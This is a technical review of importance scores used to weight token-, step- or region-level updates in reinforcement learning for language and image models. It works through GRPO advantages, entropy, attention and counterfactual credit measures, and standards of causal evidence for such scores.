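# Standards of evidence for importance scores that weight training updates

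## How an importance score enters a training update

An importance score is a number that a training method attaches to one part of a model's output, such as a word, a reasoning step or a patch of an image, to estimate how much that part mattered to the result. Developers of language models and image generators use these scores in reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a grader rewards it, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. The reward usually covers the whole output, so it doesn't show which parts were good or bad. A solution with one slip can receive the same zero as a solution that is nonsense from the first line. Importance scores are a way to guess which parts mattered with little computation. The optimiser typically makes a larger change where the score is high and a smaller one, or none, where it is low.

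Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of an output were responsible for its reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) collects 69 papers on credit assignment in language models alone, all from January 2024 to July 2026. Much of the interest comes from the length of outputs. An answer to a hard competition problem can exceed 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and training has only a single mark of right or wrong for all of them.

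### From reward to update

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over the next token. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is then added to the text. A rollout is one complete response, and the reward normally arrives only at its end. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes that reward, often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

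The policy gradient turns rewards into learning. For every token in a rollout, calculus gives the direction in which to move the parameters so that this token, in this context, becomes more probable. The optimiser adds up these directions, each multiplied by a number called the advantage:

update ∝ Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(tokenₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here π is the policy and Aₜ is the advantage at position t, which measures how much better the outcome was than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the sampled token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the update without biasing it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the lack of bias. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so the effect of subtracting the same baseline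 whichever token is sampled cancels out on average.

Older methods trained a second model, about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a second model. It samples several rollouts of the same prompt (64 in that paper's experiments), uses their average reward as the baseline, and gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. According to Yang and colleagues, methods without a second model now dominate practice.

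### Eight rollouts, two of them correct

Suppose a policy attempts one maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives an advantage of +0.75 to every token in the two correct rollouts and −0.25 to every token in the six wrong ones. Across the eight rollouts, the advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 0.75 equals 6 × 0.25. If all eight had succeeded or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the policy's update.

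The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.433, which gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. For a success rate p, *SPPO* (2026) derives the general expressions √((1−p)/p) for a correct rollout and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to this division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It multiplies the advantages by about 3 when one rollout in eight succeeds and by 2 when four in eight do, so prompts with very high or very low success rates gain weight relative to those with rates near one half. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, keeps the plain difference from the mean. It also drops the division by response length, under which a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. The examples below use the plain difference.

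With equal credit, the opening pleasantry, the decisive substitution and the final full stop in a correct rollout all receive +0.75. Mishra and colleagues call this a credit assignment failure. *ERPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2027) more carefully treats giving all tokens one advantage as a choice of estimator, not a claim that all tokens contribute equally. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that, with a large enough group, GRPO's equal advantages recover the correct token-level credit on average, up to a scaling factor for each prompt.

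In the group of eight, for example, if all the rollouts open with the same token, its contributions sum to 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0, and the update leaves its probability unchanged. If both correct rollouts and one wrong one then choose the same second token, its contributions sum to 1.25, and it becomes more likely. With many samples of the same context, the contributions to filler tokens cancel and useful choices become more likely. But in long responses most contexts occur only once, so any token in a lucky rollout becomes more likely, whether or not it helped. The complaint against equal credit is therefore mainly about noise in small groups.

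### Mask, multiplier, added term

The bluntest way to use a score is as a mask. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compute the policy's uncertainty at every token, then multiply the advantage by one for the most uncertain 20% of tokens in a batch and by zero for the rest. If each of the eight rollouts is 100 tokens long and the group is the whole batch, 160 of the 800 tokens keep their advantage, which is +0.75 in the correct rollouts and −0.25 in the wrong ones. The other 640 contribute nothing. Wang and colleagues still divide the total by all the tokens, so the 160 are not given more weight to make up for the rest.

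The mask doesn't change the sign of any token's update, so an uncertain token in a wrong answer still becomes less likely. But it can unbalance the upward and downward totals. With 20 surviving tokens in each rollout, both totals are 30. If the wrong answers are more uncertain and contain 140 of the 160 surviving tokens, the totals become 15 upward and 35 downward.

A multiplier is gentler than a mask. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the advantage by 1.5 at selected tokens, in one version the top 40% by score, and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, selected tokens would have an advantage of +1.125 or −0.375. With 40% of tokens selected, the average weight is 1.2, so the score enlarges the update as well as redistributing it. Other methods prevent this by rescaling the weights. In *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal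 Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the weights average exactly one over each response. The same is true in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Its method, OAR, shrinks the weights of low-scoring tokens towards zero, raises those of high-scoring tokens by up to a factor of three, and then rescales them all. If the mask in the example were also rescaled to an average of one, and each rollout kept 20 tokens, every kept token would have a weight of five and an advantage of +3.75 or −1.25.

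An importance score does not by itself determine a token's weight, and two methods that measure much the same property use it in opposite ways. OAR gives the largest weights to the tokens whose alteration most disturbs the model's final answer. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) also scores tokens by counterfactual sensitivity, but gives the most sensitive ones the smallest weights.

A score can also enter as an added term. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) adds a length penalty to the reward that counts only tokens a separate model rates as insignificant. Because the reward feeds into the group mean, penalising one rollout changes the advantage of every token in all eight, whatever the token's own score. If the penalty takes 0.2 off one of the two correct rollouts, the mean falls to 0.225, and the advantages become +0.575 for that rollout, +0.775 for the other correct one and −0.225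 for the six incorrect ones. Rewards for single steps spread less widely. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps.

Some methods add the term to the advantage directly. As a comparison for OAR, Li and colleagues use a bonus that grows with the policy's uncertainty, up to a fixed fraction of the advantage's size. If that fraction is one half, the advantage of an uncertain token in a correct rollout can rise from +0.75 to +1.125, just as it would under a multiplier of 1.5. In a wrong rollout, the bonus can reduce the penalty on an uncertain token by moving its advantage from −0.25 to −0.125, whereas the multiplier would increase the penalty by moving it to −0.375.

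Both the attention method and *ERPO* hold the weights constant while computing the gradient, so the optimiser does not directly raise or lower the scores. These scores are easy to confuse with GRPO's importance ratio, which *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) examines. The ratio is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that generated the rollout. It corrects for stale samples and does not measure how much the token mattered.

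### What the scores measure

Token entropy, the most common score for text, measures the policy's uncertainty over the next token. It equals −Σ p log p over the whole vocabulary, which is zero when one token has all the probability. In more than a million tokens from the model Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that about half had entropy below 0.01 and a fifth had entropy above 0.672. Words such as "however" and "suppose" had high entropy, while tokens that completed a partly written word had low entropy.

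The attention a token receives, meaning how much the model draws on it when writing later tokens, is another signal from inside the model. Li and colleagues average this attention over the tokens 10 to 100 places later. Gradient sensitivity measures how quickly some quantity would change if a token's internal representation shifted slightly. The fast version of OAR uses the gradient of the model's probability distribution over its final answer, while the slow version blanks out each token in turn and recomputes that distribution. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses gradients from a reward model instead.

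Other scores come from a second model's output. The insignificance labels in *Not All Tokens Matter* come from LLMLingua-2, a classifier built to compress prompts. *CAPO* (2025) uses a language model as a judge to list the wrong steps in a rollout. It can combine several such lists by voting, and it penalises the tokens in the steps identified as wrong.

Diffusion and flow image generators start from noise and remove it in a series of steps, and plain GRPO gives each step the same advantage. *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) weights each step by its noise level, on the reasoning that noisy early steps leave the most room to explore. *Learning to Credit the Right Steps* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weights each step by how far it moves the unfinished image towards the finished one.

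Some importance scores apply to regions of the image rather than to parts of the generation process. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026) rewards each piece of lettering in an image separately, so that a misspelt shop sign does not count against the well-drawn letters beside it. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) favours the image tokens whose predictions change most under guidance from the prompt. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) builds a map from the gradient of the reward, and reports that the regions with the largest raw gradients were often irrelevant to the prompt.

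### Four claims that a score can support

That discovery shows why a developer's claims about a score matter. Zhang warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into a single unspecified "credit". One example is the word "however" in one of the six wrong rollouts, where the policy's entropy was high enough for the mask to keep it.

The modest, descriptive claim is that the policy was uncertain at that point. The policy's own probabilities are enough to establish this without an experiment. Descriptive claims about attention and noise levels don't need an experiment either. A classifier's label or a judge's grade needs more evidence, because a claim such as "this step is wrong" can be false, and someone has to check it against the step.

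A causal claim is that a different token at that point would have changed the outcome, or at least its odds. Entropy alone cannot establish this. Testing it requires changing the token, letting the response continue, and comparing the results. In arguing for OAR, Li and colleagues point out that entropy can be high simply because several phrasings would work equally well. Yu and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones and found that accuracy fell more when the replacements were at high-entropy positions. They present this result as motivation rather than causal identification, because a random token also disturbs the text that follows it.

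Testing the claim that the weights help training requires comparing a policy trained with them to an otherwise identical policy trained without them. This claim can be true even when the causal claim is false. Wang and colleagues suggest that their mask may work by maintaining the policy's exploration, which would not require the tokens it keeps to have decided any particular answer. A score could also identify the decisive tokens perfectly and still not improve training, if the group was already large enough for GRPO's averaging to isolate them.

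The last claim is that the score keeps its meaning as the policy changes. Most of these scores come from the model being trained, so evidence from the starting model is not enough, and the measurement has to be repeated later in the run. Wang and colleagues did this for the ranking of positions by entropy. They took responses from a trained 14-billion-parameter model and recomputed the entropies with earlier versions of it. After 1,360 training steps, 86.67% of the positions in the top fifth were also in the starting model's top fifth, so the ranking was fairly stable in that run. This overlap doesn't show whether changing the tokens at those positions affected the answer as much at the end of training as at the start. Testing that would require interventions on both models.

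## What it means for a step to have mattered

The claim that a word or a tool call changed the outcome is partly a claim about what would have happened after a different choice. To test it, one must first specify the alternative choice, the policy that continues from there, and the grader that scores the result. Zhang includes all three in a single definition, which applies equally to a token, a reasoning step, a tool call or a message between agents.

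### The effect of one step

For a unit u of a rollout, Zhang defines the effect as an expected difference between two rewards:

effect(u) = E[ R(action taken) − R(reference action) ]

Both rewards come from runs that start in the same state, just before u. A researcher restores that state, carries out the action that the policy took, and lets the run finish. The researcher then restores the state again and does the same with a reference action, drawn from a distribution declared in advance. The same policy finishes both runs, with the same length limit, grader and handling of random draws. E is the average over many such pairs.

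Changing any of these choices defines a different quantity. Take the word "however" in one of the six wrong rollouts from the earlier example. Suppose that at this point the policy writes "however" with probability 0.6, "therefore" with 0.3 and "wait" with 0.1, and that it then reaches a correct answer 20%, 40% and 50% of the time, respectively.

| Reference action | Chance of success after the reference | Effect of "however" |
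|---|---|---|
| "therefore" | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| One of the three words, with equal chances | 0.37 | −0.17 |
| A fresh draw from the policy | 0.29 | −0.09 |
| The policy's most likely word | 0.20 | 0 |

All four numbers are correct. In the last row, the most likely word is "however" itself, so the effect is zero even though both alternatives are better.

*Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) points out this ambiguity, which arises whenever there are more than two possible actions, and resolves it by averaging over the policy's own choices. *DeltaTrace* (2026) states that if the reference is drawn independently from the policy, the expected difference equals the action's standard advantage, which is the expected reward after that action minus the expected reward from that state overall (third row of the table). GRPO's advantage is a rough estimate of the same quantity, made from one outcome per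 rollout and one baseline for the whole prompt.

Changing the reference policy can redistribute credit across a whole run. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, studied a small grid puzzle in which an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 moves. They replaced subsets of the moves with those of a reference policy and averaged the change in outcome due to each move. With a random reference policy, all the moves received nearly equal credit because each had to be right, though credit tapered off once the door was open. With a reference policy that could already walk towards the goal but ignored walls, the moves after the door received almost no credit, while picking up the key and unlocking the door kept their credit.

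### Skill, luck and the policy that carries on

*Skill or Luck?* (2024) illustrates a zero effect with a lottery. Two people buy tickets and one wins. The winner's choice of numbers led to the prize, but in a fair lottery every choice has the same expected prize, so the choice had no effect in the sense defined above.

Li and colleagues turned this into a test for credit assignment methods. In their simplest version, the first action selects one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, the last action earns a reward of 1 or 0, depending on which option is chosen. On the "luck" branch, a coin flip determines the reward regardless of the last action. If one rollout from each branch earns a reward of 1, equal credit gives their last actions the same score. But compared with a random choice, the last action raises the expected reward by 0.5 on the skill branch and doesn't change it on the luck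 branch.

The definition has to include the continuation policy because the first action's effect depends on it. If the policy picks its last action at random, each branch has an expected reward of 0.5, and choosing between them has no effect. Once the policy has learned the right last action, the expected reward is 1 on the skill branch and still 0.5 on the luck branch, so choosing skill over luck has an effect of +0.5. Li and colleagues want the first action to get more credit on a successful skill run than on a lucky one, even under the random policy. Their method does this by keeping much of the observed run fixed while it swaps actions in and out. It therefore explains one success, whereas Zhang's definition measures the average effect of a choice.

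Training changes the continuation policy at every update, so any measured effect can go out of date. Yang and Huang (2026), in *When Does Action Credit Need Updating?*, asked how often this would change a decision. In one of their examples, a retail agent can begin a refund request by checking either the order's status or the customer's eligibility. An update that makes the agent better at recovering from failed tool calls may improve both routes and leave the better one ahead. The ranking of two actions always stays the same if the gap between them changes by less than its original size.

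Yang and Huang compared 864 pairs of actions from 288 simulated tool-use tasks and found no reversals after small policy updates and one (0.116%) after moderate updates. They counted only reversals above a preset size. These figures are reassuring for a single update, but a training run can apply more than a thousand. The overall size of an update also poorly predicted how far the gaps moved. They moved much more when the update changed behaviour in situations that only one of the two actions tended to lead to.

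### What an experiment can identify and a log cannot

Zhang's first proposition gives conditions under which an experiment measures the effect. The researcher must restore the same effective state before each branch, both actions must be possible there and have a consistent meaning, and the branches must share the policy, length limit, grader and treatment of randomness. Then the average of n measured differences is unbiased:

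E[ (1/n) Σᵢ ( Rᵢ(action taken) − Rᵢ(reference action) ) ] = effect(u)

The effective state is everything that can influence what follows. For an agent, it includes files, databases and web sessions the agent may never have seen. For plain text generation, it includes the model's cached computations and the state of its random sampler, so feeding the same words back in can give a slightly different run.

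Whether the branches share their random draws or use fresh ones affects the noise in the measurement but not the quantity it estimates. In an extreme case from Li and colleagues, the reward is 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if the agent chooses a particular action. If both branches use the same coin flip, every pair gives a difference of exactly 1. With separate flips, the differences are −99, 1 or 101, and the researcher would need about 20,000 pairs to bring the standard error down to 0.5.

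The second proposition concerns what someone can learn from logs alone. Zhang proves that the text before an action, the action and the reward may not determine even whether the effect was positive or negative. In the proof, a fair coin is hidden from the log. The preceding text is always the same, the action always equals the coin (1 for heads, 0 for tails), and the reward is always 1. The log therefore contains nothing but successes, half of them after action 1 and half after action 0. It doesn't show what the other action would have earned, and there are at least two possibilities:

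| Hidden coin | Action in the log | Reward in the log | Reward for the other action in world A | Reward for the other action in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 always succeeds, while action 0 succeeds only when the coin is 0. The effect of choosing 1 over 0 is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = +½. In world B, action 0 always succeeds, while action 1 succeeds only when the coin is 1, so the effect is ½(1 − 1) + ½(0 − 1) = −½. The two worlds produce identical logs, no matter how much data is collected. A language model that judges steps by reading transcripts can't tell the worlds apart unless it knows something about the task that isn't in the transcript. But an experimenter who chose action 0 regardless of the coin could soon tell them apart, because action 0 would fail half the time in world A and never in world B.

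Logs can still support a causal estimate under two further conditions, exchangeability and positivity. Exchangeability means that among cases with the same recorded state, the choice of action was unrelated to how well each action would have worked. Positivity means that both actions had some chance of occurring in that state. If the recorded state is only the text, the coin example violates exchangeability, because the coin controls both the action and the rewards. If the log also records the coin, exchangeability holds but positivity fails, because each side of the coin always comes with the same action.

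Ordinary text generation is an easier case because the policy draws each token at random given the text before it. But most contexts in long responses occur only once, so the log has no data on the other tokens the policy could have drawn.

### Four tiers of evidence and a card for declaring them

From these results, Zhang derives four tiers of evidence. The strongest, restored-interventional evidence, comes from running both actions from the same restored state. The second, observational-causal evidence, comes from logs together with an explicit argument for exchangeability and positivity. In the third, model-relative evidence, a model predicts how the alternative would have gone. The HCAPO method, for example, has a language model read a finished run and write alternative continuations for each turn, but doesn't execute them. The last tier, predictive or proxy evidence, covers scores that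 aren't based on any such comparison. It includes the entropy and attention scores from the previous section and the verdicts of judge models, unless they have been calibrated against measured effects.

A score from the lowest tier can still be useful in training. Zhang's example is CARL, which updates an agent only on its high-entropy actions and matched training on every action with 72% fewer gradient updates. Zhang accepts this as evidence of efficiency, but not as evidence that entropy measures causal contribution or that the skipped actions had negligible effects.

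Zhang also proposes a form, the CA-ID Card, on which researchers would state what they measured. The last column of the table below shows the form completed for a hypothetical test of the word "however".

| Field | What the researcher declares | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and estimand (the quantity to estimate) | The unit, the reference action and the difference of interest | One token, a reference drawn from the policy, and the difference in the chance of a correct answer |
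| Effective state | What the state contains, and whether the researcher observed, matched or restored it | Prompt and earlier text restored, cached computations rebuilt |
| Intervention provenance | Whether the alternative came from a real rerun, a resumed decoder, a restored environment, a match in the logs or a model's prediction | Real rerun from the text |
| Downstream protocol | Continuation policy, length limit, grader and handling of random draws | Current policy, 10,000 tokens, automatic answer checker, fresh draws |
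| Support and uncertainty | Whether both actions can occur, the number of repetitions and the precision sought | 400 pairs, for a standard error of about 0.03 |
| Optimization interface | How the score enters the reward, advantage, mask, target or loss weight | Multiplier on the token's advantage |

Zhang pairs the declarations with checks. For example, the conclusion should hold under other plausible choices of unit and reference, and anyone using an approximate form of replay should compare it with exact replay on a shared subset of cases. A claim is invalid if the sign is wrong or the result doesn't reach the precision set in advance. The check for the last field is an ablation, a training run without the credit component but with the same model, data, optimiser and budget.

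The hypothetical entry also shows why developers use proxies. Measuring one token with 400 pairs takes 800 completed answers, and the answer that contains it may have thousands of tokens.

Zhang audited 42 papers that propose credit assignment methods, and 39 of them reported an ablation. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget between the new method and its comparison, and 21 did so partly. Ten papers repeated the training, seven repeated only the evaluation, and 21 reported no uncertainty. Repeating the evaluation doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs. These counts imply that at least 29 of the 42 papers reported an ablation without clear evidence of repeated training. Of the 15 papers on reasoning, just one repeated its training. For replay, the available count covers only the design of the methods, and 19 of the 42 explicitly address situations in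 which nobody can reproduce an intervention exactly.

The survey has a single author, and the 42 papers are not a random sample of the survey's 56 core methods. Two researchers independently coded six design features of each paper, including the one about replay, and agreed on 223 of 252 judgements, or 88.5%. That figure doesn't cover the counts for ablation, budget and uncertainty, which come from a separate audit. Zhang also acknowledges that no independent authors or reviewers have tried the card yet.

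### Why a useful signal need not rank steps by effect

All this matters less for training in one respect, because a policy can still learn well from scores that put the steps in the wrong order. GRPO uses one baseline for the whole prompt, but the update doesn't need that to be unbiased. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that any baseline leaves the update unbiased if it doesn't depend on the sampled action. A method can therefore subtract a different baseline at every position, computed in any way from the text so far.

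Suppose that in one rollout the policy's choice at step 3 had an effect of +0.4 and its choice at step 7 had an effect of +0.1. Subtracting 0.5 from the score of every possible choice at step 3 changes the two scores to −0.1 and +0.1, which reverses their ranking and makes a helpful choice look harmful. The average update stays the same because all the choices at step 3 lose the same amount. For the expected update to be right, the scores must correctly compare the choices available at each step, but they can still rank the steps by importance incorrectly.

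In a related result, *CREDO* (2026) proves that credit assigned to single steps has the same expected gradient as giving every step the outcome's advantage. The same is true of any fixed mixture of the two. The proof doesn't extend to mixtures whose proportions depend on the data at each step, or to dividing by the random length of an action.

The case for measuring effects then rests on results with noisy rewards. Li and colleagues prove that their causal credits give the same expected gradient as the raw reward, so any benefit has to come from needing fewer samples. In their skill-and-luck task, several older methods matched or beat theirs without added noise, but theirs did best when they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to rewards of at most 1. In another task, where only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise was larger still, their method succeeded in every run, against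 about 58% for a basic policy gradient and 5% for PPO, a widely used refinement of it. Their method needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, and in this task it used twice as many simulated steps per episode.

The most accurate estimates of each step's effect do not always give the most accurate update. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained search agents using replayed decisions, restoring the state of the agents' tools and running alternative actions. They checked their credit estimates in a small artificial environment where they could enumerate every possible future. When they spread the replays evenly over decisions, the typical error in estimated credit was 0.0649. Concentrating the replays where errors would most disturb the update raised that error slightly, to 0.0666, but reduced the squared error of the gradient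 by about 7%.

Meng and colleagues also prove that the reference must not depend on the action the policy took. An experimenter testing whether "however" mattered can easily break this rule by accident, by comparing it only with other words. That divides each word's advantage by the probability that the policy would have chosen something else. The effect of "however" grows from −0.09 to −0.225, a factor of 2.5, while the effect of the rarer "wait" grows by a factor of only 1.1. The comparison is a good description of "however", but using it as a training signal changes the direction of the expected update.

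The freedom to rank steps wrongly also applies only to terms that a method adds or subtracts. Most of the scores in the previous section multiply the advantage instead. A multiplier that depends only on the earlier text, such as token entropy, keeps the expected direction of the update at each position but changes how much that position counts relative to the others. A bad ranking of steps can therefore distort the expected update when used as a weight, though not when used as a baseline.

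## Correlational checks on importance scores

Developers often defend an importance score by showing that it agrees with human labels, highlights tokens that look important to a reader, or overlaps with another score. These correlational checks take little compute because they use finished responses, without changing a token and running the policy again. But the score may track something that merely accompanies importance, such as a token's type or position.

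### Human labels for token significance

*Not All Tokens Matter* bases its length penalty on ratings from LLMLingua-2, the prompt-compression classifier. To check those ratings on mathematical reasoning, the researchers labelled the tokens in 100 samples by hand. On average, they agreed with 80% of the classifier's "significant" ratings, and the classifier found 92% of the tokens they had marked as significant. The average F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.85.

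The paper gives no baseline for these numbers, but another of its results allows a rough estimate. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the classifier rated about 71% of a policy's tokens significant. If the share was similar in the labelled samples, the researchers would have marked about 62% of the tokens as significant. Calling every token significant would then give an F1 score of 0.76, only about 0.09 below the classifier's 0.85. The classifier's errors matter most on the tokens it rates insignificant, because the penalty applies to those. Under the same assumption, the researchers had marked about one in six of them as significant.

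A bigger difficulty is that the labels largely reflect word type. The researchers mostly marked numbers, formulas, key derivation steps and essential verbs as significant, and linking words, fillers and conjunctions as insignificant. Agreement therefore shows that the classifier and the researchers sort words into similar types. The entropy mask of Wang and colleagues does nearly the opposite with linking words such as "however", often keeping them. Both selections look sensible when highlighted on a page, so we can't choose between them on that basis.

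*Not All Tokens Matter* also gives a proof that deleting the insignificant tokens barely raises the error rate. The proof assumes that each insignificant token carries almost no information about the answer, which is close to what the labelling was supposed to check. The assumption also applies to tokens only one at a time. Suppose the sign of an answer is the product of two independent earlier signs, each equally likely to be plus or minus. Neither sign alone carries any information about the answer's sign, but together they determine it, so deleting both would lose that information.

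### The preplan-and-anchor rhythm

When a language model writes a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of one over the text so far. Li and colleagues, whose attention method multiplies advantages by 1.5, studied these weights in Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They sorted the heads by how far back each one looks on average. Averaging the heads with the shortest reach gave a local attention map, and averaging those with the longest reach gave a global one. They then defined two measures:

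look-back distance of token t = Σₛ A_local(t, s) · min(t − s, 10)

future influence of token s = average of A_global(t, s) over later tokens t

Here A(t, s) is the attention from token t to the earlier token s. If a token's local attention is split 0.5 on the previous token, 0.3 on the token three places back and 0.2 on the token forty places back, its look-back distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.4. Distances above 10 count as 10, which stops a single distant token from dominating the result.

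Li and colleagues describe a two-beat rhythm. At the start of a phrase, the model looks further back and writes an introductory "preplan" token. At the same position or just after it comes an "anchor", a token that much of the later text attends to. They measured three associations in 70 problems:

| Association | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy at peaks of look-back distance | 0.361 | 0.239 |
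| Influence peaks that two different sets of heads share | 60.8% | 22.4% |
| Influence peaks that coincide with or follow a look-back peak | 52.5% | 36.9% |

The evidence for the rhythm itself is in the last row. About half of the anchors fit the rhythm, but more than a third would fit it if their positions were random. The second row is weaker support than it looks, because both sets of heads belong to the same model processing the same text.

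Sentence structure could also produce these associations. Li and colleagues observe that commas, full stops and line breaks consistently attract attention across many layers and heads. Their chance figures ignore token type, so they can't distinguish planning from punctuation as the cause of the pattern. Shuffling peaks only among tokens of the same type would be a stricter comparison. Li and colleagues called the pattern a "mechanism" in their 2025 preprint, but a "regularity" in the abstract of the 2026 conference version.

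Li and colleagues also ran a small perturbation test to go beyond correlation. At a chosen position, they forced the model to write one of its other likely tokens, let it continue, and measured the overlap in content words between the new continuation and the old one. The overlap was 0.534 after changes at high-influence positions and 0.631 after changes at low-influence ones, and it was lower for the high-influence positions in 87% of trials. They conclude that anchors causally organise the reasoning that follows.

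The test shows that changes at high-influence positions alter more of the later wording. But it measures overlap in vocabulary, while the reward depends on the answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model is working out how much a man spends on yogurt. Changing "much" to "many" near the start reduced the overlap to 0.383, yet the model still reached the correct $75. Changing the same word to "long" led the model to answer a different question, about how many days of yogurt $50 would buy. Both changes gave low overlap, but only the second affected correctness. Li and colleagues also don't describe matching the two groups of positions by token type or by how plausible the replacement was.

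### An older dispute about attention

Researchers debated whether attention weights indicate importance well before anyone used them to weight training updates. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights in recurrent text classifiers often correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance. They could also often find a very different set of attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction.

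In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each input, without requiring any trained model to produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention, the substitute weights guided a simpler model less well than the originals did. They also found that on some datasets equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, which left little for attention to explain there. The exchange showed that whether attention explains a model's predictions depends on the task and on what counts as an explanation, so researchers have to test each use separately.

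### Following attention to the answer

A token can receive plenty of attention from text that never affects the answer. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, try to correct for this with FlowTracer, which follows attention over several steps. It treats the tokens as a network in which W(i, k) is the attention that a later token k pays to token i. Working backwards from the answer, it computes how strongly each token connects to it:

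reach(i) = Σₖ W(i, k) · reach(k)

FlowTracer sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer and scores each token by how much passes through it. It replaces W(i, k), the weight of the link from token i to a later token k, with W(i, k) · reach(k) / reach(i), so the links leaving a token add up to one. Suppose three later tokens attend to a token with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and have reaches of 0, 0.5 and 1. The token's own reach is 0.6 · 0 + 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.2. The strongest link falls to zero because it leads to a token with zero reach, and the other two each carry half of the token's flow.

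Dong and colleagues tested the score on 500 GSM8K problems. They cut each response at a random point, masked 20% of the tokens before the cut so that the model couldn't draw on them, and had it write the rest again.

| Masked tokens | Final answer changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

This is better evidence than word overlap because it concerns the final answer. But high-flow tokens are typically punctuation marks, line breaks and recurring symbols, while nouns and verbs tend to have low flow. Masking many delimiters at once might disrupt the model's reading of the text, regardless of the reasoning in it. Masking a fourth group of randomly chosen delimiters would have tested this.

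Dong and colleagues examined token types in training. Plain GRPO averaged 37.1% on five maths benchmarks, and their full method averaged 39.4%. Giving extra credit only to high-flow delimiters reached 38.8%, about three quarters of the gain, while high-flow content words alone reached 37.6%. Since they still used flow to choose among the delimiters, this doesn't show that crediting any punctuation would give the same gain. When they varied the format of the final answer, at least 93% of the selected tokens stayed the same. They explicitly do not claim that attention fully explains a model's reasoning.

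### Divergence between video answers

Dang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Video Reasoning with Focused Thinking*, score the text that a model writes when it answers questions about videos. They compare all the rollouts in a group at the same position number:

D(t) = Σᵢ KL( pᵢ(t) ‖ average of all p(t) )

pᵢ(t) is the policy's distribution over the next token at position t of rollout i. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The method rescales D so that the position with the lowest value gets a weight of 0 and the one with the highest gets 1 + α, with α adjustable. Dang and colleagues reason that positions where the rollouts diverge carry more information than stock phrases.

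Aligning two texts by position number works poorly. Suppose two rollouts read "The ball hits the cube" and "So the ball hits the cube", and the policy is unsure only of the first word. At position one, both rollouts have the same context and therefore the same distribution, so the divergence is zero and the only real choice gets the lowest weight. At each of the next four positions, the formula compares two different words, so the divergence is at its maximum even though both rollouts make the same statement. After the shorter rollout ends, the formula substitutes a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so the last word of the longer rollout scores almost as high.

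The main evidence for this score comes from training results and examples of better reasoning. In one example, the trained model uses Archimedes' principle to find the density of a stone, while a model trained with an earlier method assumes a volume. This example illustrates a better policy, but it doesn't test which tokens mattered.

The training results are also hard to attribute to the choice of tokens. On CLEVRER, a set of questions about colliding objects, accuracy was 41.2% with GRPO, 48.6% with α set to zero and 50.4% with the full method. Dang and colleagues describe α = 0 as removing the token weights. If so, most of the gain over GRPO came from something else. But in their formula, α = 0 keeps the weights and shrinks them all by the same factor. If the formula is right, the last 1.8 points came from larger weights overall, not from a better selection of tokens.

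### Scaffolding and content in token entropy

Entropy has a similar problem with token types. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, divide the vocabulary into scaffolding, a list of 71 connectives plus formatting tokens, and content, which is everything else. The entropy at any position then splits exactly into three parts:

H = H(scaffolding or content?) + s · H(which scaffolding?) + (1 − s) · H(which content?)

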